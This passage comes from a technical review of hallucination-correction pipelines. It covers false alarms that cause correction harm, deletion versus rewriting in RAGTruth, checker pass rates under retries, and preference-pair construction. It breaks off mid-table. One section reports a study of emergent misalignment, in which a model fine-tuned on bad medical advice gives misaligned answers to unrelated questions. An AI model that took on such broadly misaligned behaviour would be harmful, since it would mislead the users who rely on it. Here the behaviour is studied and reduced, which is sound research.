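When the detector flagged a correct claim, the rewrite introduced an error in 15 of 75 cases, or 20%. When the detector flagged a real error, the rewriter replaced it with another error in 4 of 59 cases, or 7%. With so few cases, the difference is only borderline significant, but false alarms accounted for 15 of the 19 errors that rewriting introduced.

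GPT-5.4 kept the original claim in only 12 of the 75 false alarms, and it may have had little basis for keeping more. The published description of the rewriting prompt mentions the refuted claims and a one-sentence reason for each, but no guideline passages to check them against.

#### Claims that survive in a weaker form

Masimov and colleagues call a claim "narrowed" if the rewrite keeps it but makes it weaker and easier to defend. This happened to 17 of the 75 wrongly flagged claims, slightly more than the number that suffered correction harm. GPT-5.4 weakened them despite an instruction in its prompt not to hedge.

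A weaker claim is usually still true, so a test that counts only errors will not detect the damage. But the reader loses information, as when "in 2011" becomes "later". In a medical guideline, weaker wording can also be wrong, because "is recommended" and "should be considered" are different grades of advice. Confusing such grades, or reversing the direction of a recommendation, accounted for 14 of the 59 real errors in the audit.

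Some rewriting prompts explicitly call for weaker wording. In *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents, the prompt tells the rewriter to "remove or weaken unsupported claims" when there is too little evidence to correct them. This is sensible when the flag is right, but after a false alarm it removes or weakens correct content. Explanatory detail is probably most at risk. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a model wrongly flagged 52.9% of 138 sound answers, but only 23.2% after the elaboration was deleted.

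Rewriting weakened 11 of the 18 claims that only another source supported. Weakening them may be the right edit if the goal is to train a model that says no more than its source does.

#### Why a finished loop can still leave an error

The correction loop stops when the detector no longer refutes anything. The paper calls this convergence, and 85.2% to 95.1% of loops reached it, depending on the retrieval set-up. Convergence shows only that the last version passed the detector. The rewriter may have fixed the error, but it may also have weakened the claim until it passed, or written a new error that the detector missed.

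Under the stopping rule, a correct claim that the detector keeps flagging can go through three rewrites. But if the detector misses the last remaining error in an answer, the loop ends at once and the error stays.

The detector's verdict also depended heavily on which passages were retrieved. The detector flagged 50 of the 160 distinct claims in only one of the four retrieval set-ups, although all four checked the same original answers. Rewriting a claim can change which passages are retrieved, so the verdict can change between rounds even if the claim is no more accurate.

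#### Errors left in the final answers

At the end, the 1,920 answers still contained 76 refuted claims. Of these, 49 were genuine errors and 27 were correct claims that the detector was still rejecting. The genuine errors had four origins:

- 26 were original errors that the loop had failed to fix.
- 17 came from the corrections themselves.
- 3 followed a different version of the guideline.
- 3 were other new errors.

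Correction was therefore responsible for 17 of the 49 errors left at the end, or 35%. The loop was still worth running, because the audit had found 284 real errors at the first check, almost six times as many. Only 32 final answers, or 1.7%, contained any of the remaining errors.

The 1.7% is a minimum, though, because it counts only errors that the detector was still flagging. To estimate what it had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and found five to be wrong. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 errors in 14,274 accepted claims, or roughly one for every four answers. Few of these errors would come from rewriting, since the sample came from claims accepted at the first check. But the share of final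 answers with some kind of error is probably well above 1.7%.

#### Would a better detector have prevented the harm?

Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the original detector, judge the same claims with the same prompt and passages. It would not have flagged 20 of 44 correction-harm instances (45.5%), so the pipeline would have avoided those 20 if it had required both models to agree before rewriting.

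The paper does not define these 44 instances. The number equals the 17 errors introduced by correction plus the 27 correct claims still flagged at the end, so the group may include claims that never became wrong.

The verdicts on all 606 flags show what the requirement would cost.

| Audit finding | Flags from GPT-4.1-mini | Flags that GPT-5.4 confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 284 | 234 |
| Detector error | 235 | 113 |
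| Supported by another source | 50 | 21 |
| Another guideline version | 37 | 15 |
| Total | 606 | 383 |

Acting only on confirmed flags would remove 52% of the false alarms but miss 18% of the real errors, which is a good tradeoff for training data. The other 48% of false alarms may remain partly because both models saw the same five passages, so neither could make up for a missing passage.

Some of the 113 may also have been real errors. A practicing internist reviewed the claims that the audit had labeled real errors, moved three out of that category, and confirmed the rest. The paper describes no similar review of the detector errors, so the figure of 15 harms in 75 false alarms is less certain than the count of 59 real errors.

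Another possible filter is to rewrite only the claims flagged under all four retrieval set-ups. Of these 55 distinct claims, 31 were real errors and 18 were detector errors. This filter would cut false alarms from 75 to 18, but it would leave 28 of the 59 real errors uncorrected.

### Correct answers lost in a self-correction benchmark

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, measured the same kind of damage in whole answers. It tested two correction methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using difficult science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. In chain-of-verification (CoVe), the model writes questions about its own answer, answers them, and revises. RARR looks up outside evidence before revising.

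| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers turned wrong | Starting accuracy above which revision does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 40.8% | 7.5% | 84.5% |
| RARR | 47.1% | 4.5% | 91.3% |

The last column follows from the other two. If $a$ is the share of answers that are correct at the start, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the method corrects, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

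$$(1-a)\,c - a\,m$$

This is zero when $a = c/(c+m)$. Zhang uses the same relation to explain why revision helps weak models more than strong ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, CoVe would correct about 2 answers in every 100 and spoil about 7. RARR would correct slightly more than 2 and spoil slightly more than 4. These calculations assume that both rates stay the same as the model improves, but they may not.

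The losses of 7.5% and 4.5% have a different denominator from the 20% in the cardiology audit. The benchmark counts all correct answers, including those the method left alone, while the audit counts only correct claims that the detector had flagged. In the earlier notation, the benchmark measures something like $f \times h$, and the audit measures $h$ alone. If a method wrongly flagged a quarter of all correct answers and one false alarm in five led to an error, it would introduce errors into 5% of correct answers, which is close to the benchmark's figures.

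An overall gain in accuracy can hide the loss of a substantial share of a model's correct answers. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gained 25.5 percentage points on school mathematics problems while overturning 19.1% of the answers it had originally got right. Its initial accuracy was only 17.4%, so it had few correct answers to lose.

### What carries over to preference pairs

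False alarms pose the same risk to a preference pipeline, but the 1.7% figure is a poor guide to its data. It is a share of all final answers, most of which had no flags, whereas ordinary rewrite pairs come from flagged answers. In the cardiology audit, 19 of the 160 distinct flagged claims (12%) ended in correction harm. If each claim had produced one pair, about one pair in eight would have favored a new error.

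The ratio of harmful rewrites to real errors caught rises as the original model improves. If one false alarm in five leads to an error, as in the audit, the earlier projections for RAG-HAT's detector imply about 35 harmful rewrites per 10,000 sentences, whether 7.8% or 2% of the sentences are unsupported. But at 2%, the detector would catch only about a quarter as many real errors. These figures are only illustrative, because a rewriter that can see the source may introduce errors less often.

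A harmful rewrite after a false alarm is also worse for training than a failed attempt to fix a real error. When the rewriter replaces a correct year with a wrong one, DPO makes the correct statement less likely relative to the false one, even though the model may have known the answer before training. If the original year was already wrong, the rejected response was false anyway.

Two variants of DPO address parts of this problem. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* presents a method that swaps the two responses when the chosen one is less factual. *Mask-DPO* (2025) leaves individual sentences out of the training signal if they are wrong in the chosen response or correct in the rejected one. Both methods need reliable labels. If the labels come from the detector that wrongly flagged the claim, it may again mark the correct original as wrong and accept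 the faulty rewrite. An independent detector is more likely to catch the mistake.

Weakened claims need a different remedy because both responses may be true. A pair that replaces "in 2011" with "later" trains the model to be vaguer about the date. If false alarms produce many such pairs, the model could learn to leave out dates and figures that its source supports. The cardiology study did not train a model on its corrections, so its results don't show how strong this effect would be.

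The study's rates could be too high for a pipeline like RAG-HAT. The study's detector received only five excerpts from a large collection of guidelines, whereas a detector that checks answers about a document can usually read the whole source. RAG-HAT's rewriter also receives that source. However, a weaker rewriter than GPT-5.4, such as LLaVA in the image pipeline, could follow false alarms more often.

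The study also covers only one medical specialty, relies on one doctor for expert review, and uses models from a single company. The second judge was the same model that wrote and corrected the answers, so it may miss its own errors. Clinical guidelines are full of thresholds and graded recommendations, where a small change of wording can make a claim false. Rewording may more often be harmless in news summaries and image descriptions.

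The closest evidence from actual training data comes from a data set that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built with FactCorrector. It contains 17,522 questions with corrected answers, and they used it to train a smaller model to write corrections. In a human review of 30 examples, the original answers contained on average 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims. The corrections fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones, which is about 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 correct claims lost or changed per answer. The review did not separate correct claims that had become false from those that had disappeared, or record which of them the detector had flagged. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the corrected text, rather than preference training.

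## What rewriting leaves in, adds and loses, compared with deletion and quotation

Even when a flag is correct, the rewrite can go wrong. In the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues, only 38 of the 59 real errors ended as correct claims. A pipeline could instead delete the flagged claim or replace it with text copied from the source, but each of these repairs damages answers in a different way.

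### How a rewrite can fail after a correct flag

Suppose an answer about the Marrow Lane footbridge contains these two sentences: "The bridge stayed closed for about three years, and the repairs cost the town £2 million. Despite that expense, walkers and cyclists regained it in 2011." The detector correctly flags the cost. A good rewrite would end the first sentence after "three years" and cut "Despite that expense" from the second. The table shows four bad rewrites.

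| Fault | Rewritten text | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The error survives in other words | "…and the town spent millions on the repairs." | The passage still contains no cost |
| The rewriter invents a detail | "…while engineers replaced the cables." | The passage mentions rust but no new cables |
| Supported content disappears | "Walkers and cyclists regained it in 2011." | The answer no longer mentions the three-year closure |
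| A later sentence depends on the error | "The bridge stayed closed for about three years. Despite that expense…" | The answer refers to an expense that it never mentions |

How often an error survives rewriting depends heavily on what information the rewriter is given. For *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote about 32,000 false or misleading claims to make them correct, using a written justification of what was wrong with each. A later automatic check rejected only 0.6% of the new versions as still wrong. The pipeline discarded another 9.9% because the checking models disagreed too much, so the true share of surviving errors could be higher.

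Rewriters do much worse without such help. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, had language models correct speech-recognition transcripts without access to the audio. DeepSeek-V2 changed 1,568 sentences, making 383 wrong sentences right and 98 right ones wrong. The other 1,087 were wrong both before and after, though many probably ended up with fewer errors, since a single wrong character makes a sentence count as wrong.

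The same experiments show that a rewriter can add a lot of text. With a short prompt that asked only for the corrected transcript, wrongly inserted characters rose from 0.12 to 38.76 per 100. One output continued a sentence from a novel with an invented quotation, and another repeated the word "two" over and over. Adding a step to detect errors before correcting them reduced the insertions to 2.10 per 100. The full procedure, which also included step-by-step reasoning, repeated attempts and a final check, reduced them to 0.20.

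An invented detail can also cause more errors in the next round of correction. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) describes a case in which the rewriter changed the wrong part of a summary and added a "brown threat". In the second round it tried to correct this detail and moved further off topic. By the third round, the summary was about Russian passports for Ukrainian citizens, and the loop stopped because the detector accepted it.

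The damage that stronger models do to a text seems to consist less of deletion and more of alteration. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured the damage from repeated document editing, though the models were not searching for unsupported claims. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by weaker models such as GPT-4o, but 22% to 27% with Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The rest was mostly content that the models had distorted or made up. Such changes are harder to notice from an answer's length than missing text is, because the length may stay the same.

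### When later sentences depend on the error

Removing a false claim may require removing true claims that depend on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) gives the example of a mathematical solution with a false step. A later step is true on its own, but the solution derives it from the false one, so it would have no basis if the false step were removed. A detector that checks each claim separately would accept the later step.

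Current AI systems often fail to update everything that depends on a change. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, gave three AI systems 170 editing tasks on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. None of the 510 results met every requirement. In some, the system revised a rule but left related conclusions unchanged. The requirements also included preserving formulas, among other things, so missed dependencies explain only some of the failures.

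Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested what happens to later errors after someone repairs the first one. They asked three language models 200 factual questions each and selected 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. For example, when asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where the lamp was demonstrated.

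Sadi and colleagues replaced the name with the correct one, Ichisuke Fujioka, removed everything after it, and had the model write a new continuation. Across the models, the share of answers with an error after the replaced fact fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of such errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The new continuations were about as long as the old ones, so shorter text does not explain the drop.

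However, inserting a different wrong fact helped about as much as inserting the correct one. In the 97 cases where the model continued from both versions, 45.4% of answers had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models also answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked them separately, which suggests they had very little knowledge of these subjects.

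Part of the improvement probably comes from how Sadi and colleagues chose the answers. Nearly all the original answers contained later errors, so almost any new continuation was likely to contain fewer. They acknowledge that some of the original claims may have been separate inventions that happened not to recur in the new text.

Most rewriters edit existing text, which this experiment did not test. If a rewriter changed only the engineer's name, the answer would attribute the first engineer's employer and city to Fujioka. Details that were true of the first engineer could then be false, which would be a correction harm even though the flag was right. Regenerating the rest of the answer avoids this problem, but nearly half of the new continuations still contained errors, so the detector would have to check them too. The error rate should be lower for a model that can consult a source, since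 these models worked from memory.

### Deleting, quoting and rewriting the same claims

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an August 2026 study by Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat at Leiden University, compares the three repairs on the same answers. It covers finished answers meant for readers and did not involve training a model on the results.

The study used the RAGTruth test set of 2,700 answers. A trained detector flagged 916 of them, and human annotators had marked unsupported text in 740 of these. A rule-based program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. A second detector, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5 went on to repair, which worked as follows:

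- **Deletion** removed the claim.
- **Quotation** replaced the claim with the fragment of the source that overlapped with it most. If the fragment failed a check, the claim was deleted.
- **Rewriting** had a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, correct the claim. If the new version failed the check, the pipeline tried quotation, then deletion.

The check, which Mulakkayala and colleagues call a "do-no-harm gate", looked for numbers, dates and names that were not in the source. It also ran the claim detector on the edited text.

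| Result | Deletion | Quotation | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Flagged claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Flagged claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Share of all claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Share of text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

The pipeline deleted more than half of the flagged claims even when it was set to rewrite them. The rewriter produced 1,686 new versions, and only 913 passed the gate. The results for rewriting therefore describe a mixture of rewriting, deletion and quotation, and a pipeline that accepted every new version would probably keep more text and more errors.

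#### What the repairs did to individual claims

The study gives one example from each type of task. Deletion removed all three claims entirely.

| Original claim | Quotation | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | "She could face 15 years in prison." |
| "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." | "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." | "The ambiance is classy and casual." |
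| "Scroll down to the Default browser section." | "…scroll down the page to see Web browser section." | "Scroll down to see the Web browser section." |

In the first claim, the source supports the possible criminal sentence but not the arrest date. Deletion removes both, while rewriting and quotation keep the possible sentence. In the third claim, the rewriter corrects the section name. The quotation also has the correct name, but it begins with "Step 4", which might not fit the numbering in the rest of the answer.

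The restaurant example shows the main weakness of quotation. The pipeline replaced a description of the ambiance with a complaint about the menu. The complaint passed the gate because it came from the source, but it does not correct the original claim. The study's retention measures also count it as preserved content.

A system that repairs one claim at a time can also leave broken references. If it removes the mention of an expense, it does not adjust a later sentence that begins "Despite that expense". The rewriters described earlier can make such changes because they return a whole answer.

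#### How many faulty answers remained

Three language models judged every version of every answer against the source and counted it as faulty if they found any unsupported text. The main judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, was also the claim detector, so the study added two judges from other companies.

| Judge | Original answers | After deletion | After quotation | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
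| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

According to the main judge, deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by 39.2 percentage points and rewriting reduced it by 28.4. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, although the difference between quotation and rewriting with Llama as the judge could be due to chance.

This order does not show that rewritten claims are less accurate than the claims left after deletion. An answer is faulty if it contains even one error, so an answer with more claims has more chances to fail. If a judge objects to each claim independently with probability $q$, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims is faulty is

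$$1-(1-q)^n$$

After deletion, answers averaged 5.4 claims and the main judge marked 54.4% of answers faulty, which gives a $q$ of about 13.6%. Rewritten answers averaged 6.9 claims, so with the same $q$ about 63% would be faulty, close to the judge's 65.2%. For Llama, the same calculation predicts 74%, more than the 70.5% it marked faulty. The calculation is rough because answers vary in length and errors tend to cluster, but it suggests that rewriting came last mostly because it left more text to judge.

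But deletion did more than shorten the answers. By the same method, if that many claims had been removed at random, the main judge would have rated about 82% of answers faulty.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. Descriptions of businesses based on structured data made up 63% of the answers.

| Task | Original answers judged faulty | After deletion | After rewriting | Text kept by rewriting |
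|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 96.7% | 62.8% | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| News summaries | 88.7% | 40.7% | 47.5% | 89.5% |
| Question answering | 87.3% | 38.8% | 53.0% | 79.6% |

Rewriting came closest to deletion on news summaries, where it also kept the most text. The claim detector's confidence was lowest on question answering, where it sent half of the claims to repair, compared with about a third in the summaries. With a single threshold for all tasks, the pipeline therefore edits some kinds of answer more than others.

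#### Why the order is more reliable than the sizes

The judges disagree widely about how much the repairs helped. Depending on the judge, the benefit ranges from 4.3 to 39.2 points for deletion and from 1.5 to 28.4 for rewriting. Mulakkayala and colleagues also measured agreement between each pair of judges with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The values ranged from 0.07 to 0.48.

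The comparison between repairs can still be sound, because each judge assessed all four versions of the same 916 answers. An overly strict judge finds more faults in every version, which narrows the differences between them, but there is no obvious reason for it to reverse their order. Even Gemma, which called almost every original answer faulty and so had little room to record an improvement, ranked the repairs in the same order as the other judges. The size of an improvement depends on how strict the judge is, so no single figure deserves much confidence. All three judges could also share a bias, possibly one related to length, since ordering the repairs by answer length gives the same ranking.

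The human labels are another reason to doubt the sizes of these effects. Before any repairs, the main judge found fault with 74.4% of the 176 answers in which annotators had marked no errors. After deletion, it found fault with 54.4% of all 916 answers. If deletion had removed only the errors annotators had marked, the rate should have stayed near 74% or above. Much of the improvement must come from removing text the annotators had accepted. The other two judges show the same pattern.

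#### How much sound text went to repair

The claim detector sent a lot of text to repair that the annotators had accepted. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to the annotations, and the annotators had marked 1,206 of these as errors. The detector flagged 1,035 of the 1,206, a recall of 0.858. It also flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked, so its precision was only 0.401. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would have avoided 451 of these apparent false alarms but missed 83 more errors.

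As a result, the pipeline edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had considered clean. In this group, deletion kept 74.6% of the text and rewriting kept 90.0%. When many flags are wrong, rewriting may preserve a flagged but supported claim in some form, while deletion always removes it. However, rewriting can also turn the supported claim into an error, as the previous section described.

Some of these edits were probably justified, because the original annotators missed many errors. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find RAGTruth test answers whose labels looked doubtful, and two people then reviewed each one. The reviewers found errors in 676 answers that originally had none marked, nearly two in five of all such answers. In one case, the source reports that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer has "100 passengers and 5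 crew". The most common type of error was a claim that went further than the source, such as calling a place a "common route" when the source only calls it the easiest.

If the same share applied to the 176 "clean" answers in the Leiden study, about 68 of them would contain a missed error. The real number could be higher, since a detector had already flagged all 176. Mulakkayala and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which edits removed missed errors and which damaged sound text.

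Labels also depend on what annotators count as an error. *RAGTruth* (2024), the paper that introduced the data set, classes an answer as unsupported if it treats an empty field in a business record as a "no". If the record leaves outdoor seating blank, for example, "there is no outdoor seating" is an error. A rewriter that has not been given this rule might reasonably leave the sentence unchanged.

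The study doesn't show which repair is best for readers, because nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete, useful or easy to read. For preference data, the choice of repair also affects what the model learns. Deletion gives DPO a shorter chosen response, and one way to offset this is to include pairs that penalize missing sentences. Quotation guarantees that the words come from the source, but a pipeline would need to test separately whether they address the same point.

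### Training on corrected examples instead of dropping them

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared correction with deletion by training models on the resulting data. It used supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, and deleted whole training examples rather than individual claims.

Epifano studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The training data for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, was 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chat examples. Epifano selected some of the bad examples at random, then either dropped them or replaced their answers with corrected ones from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The trained models answered 56 open questions 20 times each, and a judge counted the misaligned answers. With the data unchanged, the judge marked 28.5% of answers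 as misaligned.

| Share of bad examples treated | Misaligned answers after dropping them | Misaligned answers after correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but those at 25% and 50% are statistically significant. Correcting examples also beat dropping them by 5.1 points with a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 points when the bad advice was financial. On medical questions kept out of the training data, answers from the model trained with 25% corrections scored 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than answers from the model trained without those examples.

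Correction may do better than dropping only because it adds good data. Epifano tested this by dropping a quarter of the bad examples and adding the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. Over six training runs, the rate was 3.8 points lower than with dropping alone, but 5.1 points higher than with correction. So good medical data explains some of the benefit. Correcting the original examples may explain the rest, although the difference between correction and adding new answers was significant in only one of the two sets of three runs.

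Results from a model that had already learned the bad advice support the objection more strongly. A short round of further training on the corrected examples reduced the rate from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions worked almost as well, reducing it to 2.5%, while ordinary chat data reduced it to 14.9%.

Some corrections were still flawed. On a scale where 100 is the worst advice, the average score fell from 81.0 for the original answers to 1.7 for the rewrites, but 14 of the 1,712 rewrites (0.8%) still scored above 50. The share that failed a stricter standard was 0.5% (about 8 rewrites) with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 7.9% (about 135) with GPT-5.6 Luna. Correction beat dropping even though Epifano kept these failed rewrites in the training data.

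Epifano also had 685 of the bad answers paraphrased, with an instruction to preserve every claim, including the wrong ones. The misalignment rate was 29.6%, slightly higher than with the unchanged answers, so new wording alone brought no clear benefit. The paraphrases were about as harmful as the originals on average, but a manual inspection found that some had changed the original claims. For example, one changed "often considered harmless" to "completely safe".

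This drift toward stronger wording matters for any rewriter that rewords the sentences around a correction. If the source supports only the cautious version, the stronger one is a new unsupported claim that no flag on the original answer would mark.

The main result is harder to apply to preference pairs. Epifano's corrected examples no longer contained the bad answers, whereas DPO keeps the original answer as the rejected response and trains against it. The closest equivalent to dropping an example is discarding a whole pair. The experiment gives some reason to try repairing a doubtful pair before discarding it, but a few faulty corrections may affect a model that learns by imitation differently from one that learns from the contrast between two answers.

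## How rewrites are checked before training

The simplest way to check a rewrite is to run the detector on it again. Song and colleagues do this in RAG-HAT, and if the detector flags anything, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the answer again. They don't report a limit on attempts or how many answers never passed.

RAGTruth has 2,515 prompts outside its test set, and Qwen's answers to them produced 1,590 rewrite pairs. If Qwen answered each prompt once, about 37% of its answers never became pairs. Some of these may have failed the check, but GPT-4 Turbo probably left others unchanged, so the failure rate could be much lower than 37%.

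A detector also tends to repeat its mistakes. If it missed an unsupported sentence in the original answer and the rewriter copied that sentence, the detector will usually miss it again, so the second check is mainly useful for catching errors that the rewriter introduced.

### How many bad rewrites pass

Let $b$ be the share of rewrites that are bad, $c$ the share of bad rewrites that the checker rejects, and $g$ the share of good ones that it rejects by mistake. The share of accepted rewrites that are bad is

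$$\frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c)+(1-b)(1-g)}$$

Suppose 10% of rewrites are bad and the checker rejects 10% of the good ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 rewrites.

| | Checker catches 80% of bad rewrites | Checker catches 40% of bad rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Good rewrites accepted | 810 | 810 |
| Bad rewrites accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Bad share of accepted rewrites | 2.4% | 6.9% |

The lower catch rate is realistic if the rewriter makes the kinds of error the detector misses. RAG-HAT's detector misses about half of the unsupported sentences in news summaries.

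A stronger rewriter makes fewer errors, but its errors may be harder to catch. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found this pattern in code. On one set of programming problems, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A developer who upgrades the rewriter should measure again what share of its errors the checks catch.

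### What retrying changes

Retrying produces more pairs, but it does not make them cleaner. Let $s$ be the probability that the checker accepts a rewrite, and $a$ the probability that the rewrite is both good and accepted. Iyengar shows that if attempts are independent, the probability of ending up with a good rewrite after at most $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

The part in the large brackets is the probability that the checker accepts a rewrite within $N$ attempts. Dividing by it leaves $a/s$, which does not depend on $N$. In the example with the 80% catch rate, $a$ is 0.81 and $s$ is 0.83, so 97.6% of accepted rewrites are good however many attempts the pipeline allows.

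| Attempts allowed | Prompts that yield a pair | Prompts that yield a bad pair | Bad share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

This calculation treats all prompts as equally difficult. Suppose 80% of prompts are easy and 20% are hard, and that 5% of rewrites are bad for the easy prompts and 30% for the hard ones. The average is still 10%, but after the check, 1.2% of accepted rewrites are bad for easy prompts and 8.7% for hard ones. Rewrites for hard prompts fail the check more often, so hard prompts account for a larger share of retries. Among pairs that needed at least one retry, 3.9% are bad, and with unlimited retries the overall share of bad pairs rises from 2.4% to 2.7%.

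The worst case is a prompt that the rewriter always gets wrong, perhaps because it cannot find the right value. A checker that catches 80% of bad rewrites would let one through 20% of the time if the rewriter had one attempt, 49% with three and 67% with five. Discarding the prompt after one failure would be safer.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect on programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used standard unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find the errors it missed. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. They warn that training data collected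 by sampling until something passes can contain mislabeled examples for the same reason.

The pipeline can pass the detector's findings on each rewrite back to the rewriter, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. But this feedback doesn't help the rewriter fix errors that the detector misses.

### How AVES-DPO builds and checks its pairs

*Aligning with Your Own Voice*, an April 2026 paper, describes a more elaborate procedure called AVES-DPO. The model being trained, LLaVA-1.5, describes an image and later corrects its own description, while other models do the checking.

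An invented example, a photograph of a brown dog on a bench, shows the steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original description | A black dog sits on a bench next to a bicycle. |
| Scene graph | Objects: dog, bench, bicycle. Attribute: the dog is black. Relationships: the dog is sitting on the bench, and the bench is next to the bicycle. |
| Findings | There is no bicycle. The dog is brown. |
| Rectification | A brown dog sits on a bench. |
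| Enrichment | A brown dog on a red leash sits on a bench in front of a tree. |

A *scene graph* is a list of the objects in a description, their attributes and the relationships between them. A small language model extracts a draft graph from the text, and another refines it twice.

Two object-detection programs, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, then search the image for each object. If they agree, the pipeline accepts their result. If they disagree, two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, check the image, and the object stays "ambiguous" unless both versions agree. The two Qwen models also check attributes and relationships, but only for objects that have passed. When they reject an attribute or relationship, they try to pick a replacement of the same type, such as another color, from a fixed list. The pipeline keeps the replacement only if both models choose the same one.

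LLaVA-1.5 then corrects the description by removing or replacing the faulty items. Removal can leave the text short and dull, so in the enrichment step LLaVA-1.5 uses the image again to add visible details. The researchers prompt it not to mention any object already identified as absent in the checks. Because enrichment can introduce new errors, they run all the checks again and send failures back for correction. They allow up to three rounds for the 7-billion-parameter model and five for the 13-billion-parameter one, then discard any description that still fails.

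Enrichment makes a missed error more harmful, because the added details appear only in the chosen response, so DPO directly rewards any that LLaVA-1.5 invented.

The checks cover only 148 objects, 38 attributes and 17 relationships. "Leash" is not among the objects, so if LLaVA-1.5 had invented the leash, the description would probably still pass. The attributes are colors, three materials, four postures and a few states such as "open" or "wet", so the checks also do not cover the number of objects, the text on signs or most actions. For the smaller model's 5,200 pairs, the checks examined 19,610 objects, or nearly four per pair, but only 2,562 attributes and 897 relationships, or about one relationship for every six pairs.

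#### What the researchers measured

The paper gives no discard rate, and the researchers did not train a model on pairs made without the retry loop. It is therefore unclear how many hard images the loop removes from the data or how much it helps.

They tested the object checks separately by training models on equal numbers of pairs. The share of the trained model's descriptions that contained an invented object was 12.2% with both stages, 16.6% with only the object-detection programs, and 19.8% with only the Qwen models.

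In another test, the researchers had models correct their own descriptions using the findings, and the results suggest how many errors the second check has to catch. The share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 50.4% to 25.4% for the larger LLaVA-1.5, but only from 51.4% to 40.2% for the smaller one. The checking method was the same for both, so the smaller model was probably worse at making the corrections.

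The researchers also had GPT-4o compare the two responses in 500 finished pairs. It preferred the chosen response in 87.1% of comparisons and the rejected one in 11.3%, with the rest tied. For pairs about relationships, it preferred the rejected response 14.3% of the time. If GPT-4o is right and the 11.3% rate holds across all 5,200 pairs, nearly 600 are in the wrong order. GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, but the check does not guarantee that every pair is ordered correctly.

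#### When two detectors should agree

Requiring two detectors to agree before rewriting would have removed about half of the false alarms in the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues. But the same rule lets more errors through at the final check, because a bad rewrite passes unless both detectors flag it.

The next table assumes that each detector catches 80% of bad rewrites, wrongly rejects 10% of good ones and makes its mistakes independently of the other. As before, 10% of rewrites are bad.

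| Rule for rejecting a rewrite | Bad rewrites caught | Good rewrites rejected | Bad share of accepted rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
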